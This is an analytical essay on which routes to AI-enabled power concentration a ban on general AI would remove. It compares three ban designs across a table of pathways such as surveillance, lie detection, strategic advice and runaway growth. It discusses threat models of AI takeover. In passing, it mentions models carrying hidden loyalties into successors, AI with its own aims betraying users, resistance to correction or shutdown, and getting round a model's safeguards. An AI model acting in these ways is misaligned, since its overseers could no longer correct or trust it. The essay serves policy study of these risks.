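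Exports also give the seller some power over the buyer. A government that cannot retrain its face-matching network needs the supplier's updates, and the supplier can withhold them in a dispute. The government then depends less on its own police and more on a foreign company and the state behind it. If many governments became more autocratic through such imports, future leaders would have fewer free countries to compare with their own, although Caplan's dilemma could persist with even a few prosperous democracies.

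## Which listed power-concentration risks a ban would remove

Several published lists describe ways AI could concentrate power. The meaning of "AI" varies between lists, and many entries combine something a camera network can already do with something only a very capable general system could do. Working out what a ban on general AI would achieve requires separating the two.

### What the lists mean by AI

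*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that persuasion, surveillance and autonomous weapons could together let a small group lock in its control over society. It refers simply to "AIs", and its evidence on weapons comes from narrow systems, including simulated F-16 dogfights and a drone that probably attacked retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020 without human oversight. It goes further on government, expecting regimes to control everyone without enlisting millions of functionaries and suggesting that AI could keep a regime going after its dictator dies. Narrow systems could do some of the functionaries' work but could not carry on a dead ruler's policies.

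*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from existing lists. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 entries from 74 documents, with most entries sorted into 24 categories. One category covers power that accumulates among people with access to powerful AI. Others cover surveillance and propaganda, weapons, and the loss of human control over decisions. Only four of the 74 documents were about artificial general intelligence, and 27 never defined the kind of AI they meant. Without definitions, it is hard to tell which risks a ban would remove, since "AI surveillance" might mean a number-plate reader or a system that can outwit any intelligence agency.

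The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first edition of an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, by contrast covers only general-purpose AI, so it leaves out face-matching networks, however much power they give the police. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite the 2026 edition among their sources for risks that narrow systems do not carry. Their examples are help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Of these, hacking is the most directly relevant to a seizure of power.

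Amodei names four tools of autocracy: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He assumes that a developer of powerful AI could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks today's autocrats can be only as brutal as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that AI would remove that limit.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, groups the dangers into power grabs, economic forces and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening. Most of them depend on huge AI workforces. 80,000 Hours is concerned that a few people with the best AI could undertake something as large as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, without having to persuade anyone. The profile defines extreme concentration as a handful of people making all the important decisions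 about the future, so a dictator using narrow AI to rule one country for fifty years would not count.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies, military power grabs, economic concentration and first-mover advantages as consequences of AI that can replace human researchers. It separately describes lie detection, surveillance and AI with permanent values as ways for a regime to lock in its views.

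*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process that doesn't require anyone to plot it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests largely because they depend on people's work, and that they could serve those interests less and less as AI takes over that work. Some of the lost power might go to a few rich owners, but much of it might go to AI systems, so only part of the argument concerns power concentration in the usual sense.

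### How to sort the entries

The pathways fall into three groups, depending on whether any system the ban permits could supply the ability they need. The ban removes a pathway if no permitted system has the ability. It reduces a pathway if permitted systems have only part of the ability or supply it at much greater cost. It leaves a pathway open if they can supply the ability about as well as the list describes.

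*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies" as a single entry, but the two need to be considered separately. A military robot mainly has to recognise and hit targets, which narrow software can do. An automated ministry also has to judge cases that nobody foresaw, so narrow software can do only the routine part of its work.

The table below assumes that governments enforce the ban and that the single-task law covers composites of narrow parts. Aguirre's rules would restrict the strongest models of late 2026, while MIRI's draft would let them keep running. The ratings are judgements, and a few could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

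| Pathway | Ability it needs | Single-task ban | Aguirre's rules | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking known opponents | Matching faces and linking records | Left | Left | Left |
| Reading everyone's messages | Understanding text on any subject | Reduced | Left | Left |
| Testing supporters for lies | Telling true answers from false ones | Left | Left | Left |
| Censoring posts and ranking news | Classifying posts and predicting clicks | Left | Left | Left |
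| Persuading people in conversation | Answering whatever they say | Reduced | Left | Left |
| Shaping a person's views over years | Being useful on most subjects, remembering and planning | Removed | Reduced | Reduced |
| Using force without soldiers who might refuse | Recognising and hitting targets | Left | Left | Left |
| Taking over an army's machines by hacking | Finding and exploiting software flaws faster than defenders | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
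| Replacing officials | Judging unfamiliar cases | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Superhuman strategic advice | Planning across politics, law, war and business | Removed | Reduced | Reduced |
| Passing hidden loyalties to new models | Designing and training successors | Removed | Removed | Reduced |
| Gaining a runaway lead in technology | Improving AI with little human help | Removed | Removed | Removed |
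| Making most workers and taxpayers unnecessary | Doing nearly all paid work | Removed | Reduced | Reduced |
| Controlling the market for general models | Owning the best permitted models | Removed | Left | Left |
| Preserving a regime's aims for centuries | Applying old instructions to new situations | Removed | Reduced | Reduced |

The pathways that remain under every ban mostly depend on recognising something, such as a face, a forbidden post or a tank. The single-task ban removes pathways that depend on deciding what to do in situations no developer anticipated. The main exception is the market for general models, which that ban removes because it prohibits the models themselves.

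Lie detection may be the most underrated entry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that researchers are testing AI for it, and a ruler could use a reliable detector on his own colleagues, the people most likely to remove him. Developers could train it on lies of any kind, so the small number of past coups would not limit the training data. The detector would not need any knowledge of politics, because an interrogator could ask the questions. It is uncertain whether a reliable detector can be built. Volunteers who lie in a laboratory have little to lose, and a general who has spent months hiding a plot may behave quite differently.

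### Weapons, surveillance and propaganda

The weapons, surveillance and propaganda that Amodei describes all have narrow-AI forms, although his worst versions assume powerful AI. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could suppress dissent by following every citizen. Narrow software can keep a drone behind a moving person, so the main obstacle is manufacturing. Following each of 50 million residents day and night would take 1.2 billion drone flying hours a day. If each drone lasted 500 flying hours, factories would have to replace 2.4 million a day, more than half the number of first-person-view drones that Ukraine planned to buy in all of 2025.

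General AI might make this possible by designing better drones and running the factories, but a ruler hardly needs it. Following 10,000 suspected organisers would wear out only 480 drones a day, and most of the organisers could be followed more cheaply through their phones. The ban would prevent the more spectacular version but still allow this targeted surveillance, which would frighten most opponents just as well.

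Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Banning general AI would not change how many people must agree to an attack, because that number depends on the law, the command structure and who holds the codes, not on how intelligent the drones are.

His strongest claim about surveillance is that powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. The ban may remove less of this risk than he implies, because general AI might not be able to make such a list either. A general model might notice hints that a topic classifier misses, but citizens who expect the police to read their messages will leave fewer hints for any model to work from.

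He also expects powerful AI to be able to break into any computer system. That could matter more, because end-to-end encryption hinders surveillance far more than the cost of reading messages does. A ban would slow the search for new security flaws, but governments could still hack chosen targets' phones with spyware they already buy.

The bans would make little difference to propaganda spread through feed-ranking software or short political conversations, in which small models do nearly as well as large ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a government fact-checker that corrects most common misconceptions but lies about human rights abuses. People might trust it on abuses because it had been right about vaccines. A fact-checker that could assess any claim would be a general-purpose model, so the single-task ban would forbid it. The government could still use a narrow classifier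 to recognise certain posts and attach prepared rebuttals to them.

The hardest propaganda risk to rate is an assistant that advises someone for years. Aguirre's rules and MIRI's draft would permit some of today's chatbots but prevent much more intelligent ones. Those bans would greatly reduce an assistant's lasting influence if it comes mainly from intelligence, but very little if it comes from familiarity and trust. No experiment has yet lasted long enough to show which matters more.

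### Strategic advice

Amodei's fourth tool is a "virtual Bismarck", an AI adviser that tells a leader how to use the other three and invents further methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls a similar ability "super-strategy". Such an adviser would play opponents off against each other, exploit loopholes, find material for blackmail and predict how each important person would react. It could compare thousands of plans before recommending one.

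Narrow programs already plan very well when the rules are fixed. A chess program can list every legal move. Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022, negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game in an online league. But Diplomacy has seven players, a fixed map and an agreed way to win. A politician may face a judge who resigns, a new party, or a general whose aims nobody knows, and a program trained on the game has no way to respond to these.

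Some of this work could still be done under the single-task ban. A ruler could use one program to search stolen emails for affairs and bribes, another to rank officers by how many colleagues they influence, and a third to predict how a tax cut would affect the vote. Human advisers would have to combine the results into a plan. They would be slower than Amodei's virtual Bismarck, and an adviser capable of planning a coup might try to take power himself.

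The other two bans provide weaker protection. Under MIRI's draft, a president could ask a model from 2026 for a plan to weaken the courts. The model might refuse, but the president's staff might find a version without safeguards. The draft would at least stop the advice from getting much better, and the president's opponents could still use similar models.

### A runaway lead

All three bans would prevent the growth that makes first-mover advantages so dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the danger with two economies on the same growth path, one slightly ahead of the other. Under ordinary exponential growth, output at time t is eᵗ. An economy one period ahead is therefore always e, or about 2.7, times as large. If growth itself keeps accelerating, so that output is e^(t²), the ratio becomes

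e^((t + 1)² − t²) = e^(2t + 1).

| Time | Leader's advantage, ordinary growth | Leader's advantage, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 20 times |
| 2 | 2.7 times | 148 times |
| 3 | 2.7 times | About 1,100 times |

The follower in this example makes no mistakes and falls behind only because the leader started earlier. 80,000 Hours similarly considers whether a company or country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, or claim resources in space before anyone else can reach them, though it calls these possibilities speculative.

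Narrow systems are unlikely to produce growth of this kind. Suppose a research project has ten steps that each take a month, and machines learn to do nine of them instantly. The project now takes one month instead of ten, and better machines cannot shorten it further until they can do the last step too. A country could get rich this way, but it would not pull ahead of other countries faster and faster unless AI could also do the remaining human work, including the work of improving AI.

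Of the listed risks, this one is the strongest reason for a ban. Removing it also depends most on enforcement, because the chance of a runaway lead would tempt each country to cheat.

### Who would lose power under a ban

A ban would constrain some actors much more than others. Amodei ranks the actors he worries about, with the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He places companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to build an autocracy would be illegal or highly suspicious.

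A ban would reduce a company's chances of gaining supreme power the most. A company has no prisons and no police force to combine with cameras. Its most likely routes to supreme power, such as a runaway lead or a model with hidden loyalties that other institutions come to depend on, need general AI. A ban would do least to limit the Chinese government, the actor Amodei ranks first, because it already has the police, the cameras and control of the media.

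A ban could also protect existing AI companies from new competitors. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that five companies control the foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. They fear that this advantage will keep growing, because better models attract more users, whose data then improve the models. MIRI's draft would weaken that loop by limiting further training, but it would also prevent new competitors from training models as good as the existing ones. Companies that already owned such models could keep selling them indefinitely.

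Pathways that no ban closes would need rules about how AI is used. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer. They found that prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Rules about use could forbid police from scanning a crowd at a protest, which a ban on general AI would not. But only 22% of all the provisions they studied were binding law, and enforcement often comes only after someone has done harm. An autocrat can also exempt his own security services from such rules.

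### Why counting the rows would mislead

Counting the rows that a ban removes does not show what share of the risk it removes, because the count depends on arbitrary choices about where one pathway ends and another begins. Splitting surveillance into cameras, phones and bank records, for example, would add two rows that every ban leaves in place. Slattery and colleagues note that their database does not capture how likely or severe risks are, or how they interact.

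The way pathways interact can by itself greatly change how much risk a ban removes. Suppose a plotter can take power using either an AI strategist, with a 70% chance of success, or a force of narrow robots, with a 60% chance. If the strategist is banned, he switches to the robots, and his chance falls only from 70% to 60%. Now suppose instead that he must both identify disloyal officers, which works 80% of the time, and frighten the others into obeying, which works 50% of the time. His chance of success is then 40%, and a ban that removes either capability reduces it to zero.

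Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point about existential risk in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that blocking an essential step in a pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, but that nobody can say how much total risk has fallen without examining the alternatives. They also reject any single equation for all pathways, since misuse, accidents and competition have different causes.

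Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Over three rounds, participants rated 24 kinds of risk, saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They gave power centralization an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. They put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 18% assuming no new AI-specific safeguards, and above 10% even with practical safeguards.

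These numbers cannot fill in the table. The survey used the categories of the AI Risk Repository, so participants rated power centralization as a whole, not separately for narrow and general AI. "Catastrophic" also covered outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent and describe the results as expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. The survey suggests that many specialists take seriously the danger of power centralization within five years, but a government cannot use it to estimate how much of that danger a ban would remove.

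### Three positions on a ban

The case for treating a ban on general AI as the most important step against concentrated power rests on employers' and rulers' need for human labour. Aguirre comes close to this position when he calls his ban the first step. *Gradual Disempowerment* provides the best argument for it, although its own proposals are broader and include measuring and strengthening human influence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines could not do, such as deciding what to calculate. AI that could do this work too would leave people with much less to withhold from an employer or a ruler.

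On this argument, narrow AI is like the calculator, and a ban would preserve the leverage of workers, officials and soldiers. The argument is persuasive about taxes and administration but weaker about force. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself expects surveillance and autonomous weapons to make protest harder, and narrow systems provide much of both. Stalin also depended on millions of people, but this restrained him very little while he lived.

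Stopping short of full generality may not be enough either. In the paper's simplified model of automation, wages rise and then collapse before machines can do every task. If that is right, the capable models that MIRI's draft leaves running could already cause some of the damage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* raises a different objection, that governments could overcorrect by restricting AI to a trusted minority and prepare the way for a totalitarian regime. This objection applies most to bans with licences and exemptions, and least to a ban that also denies general AI to the government.

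Grey and Segerie attribute the concentration of state power to surveillance and to software that removes officials' discretion. Neither requires general AI, which supports the view that existing systems are enough to concentrate power. This view assumes that a ruler who already commands a police force mainly needs to stop his opponents from organising, and does not need to replace everyone who works for him.

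The Golden Shield Project and the Xinjiang platform are good evidence that such systems make repression worse. The evidence that these systems alone can keep a government in power is much weaker, since a government that could not recruit enough police could not have acted on the Xinjiang platform's lists. So far, such systems have strengthened states that were already strong.

A more sceptical view is that AI adds less to autocratic power than either side supposes. 80,000 Hours does not hold this view, but it gives several reasons why power might stay distributed. AI may be only moderately better than people at persuasion or research. Voters, journalists and today's powerful people will defend their influence if they can see what is happening. People who want to seize power may also hesitate to rely on AI that could betray them. This last reason applies only to AI with aims of its own, so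 a ban would still leave them the tools they could trust most, such as face-matching networks.

Orbán's defeat gives the sceptics some support, as does the weak link Frantz and colleagues found between digital repression and regime survival, though the survival data are too old to cover language models. Survival is also a poor measure of how much citizens suffer, since a government may imprison twice as many of them without lasting any longer.

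Much of the disagreement depends on whether a ruler can count on the few thousand people whom narrow systems still require. If they nearly always obey, a ban on general AI does little to protect citizens, because their government can already do most of what the ban is meant to prevent. The ban matters a great deal if they sometimes refuse, because it keeps the government dependent on them. If a government stayed in power after most of its police and soldiers had deserted, because its narrow machines kept working, that would be strong evidence that existing systems are enough to keep a ruler in power. No government is known to have done this.
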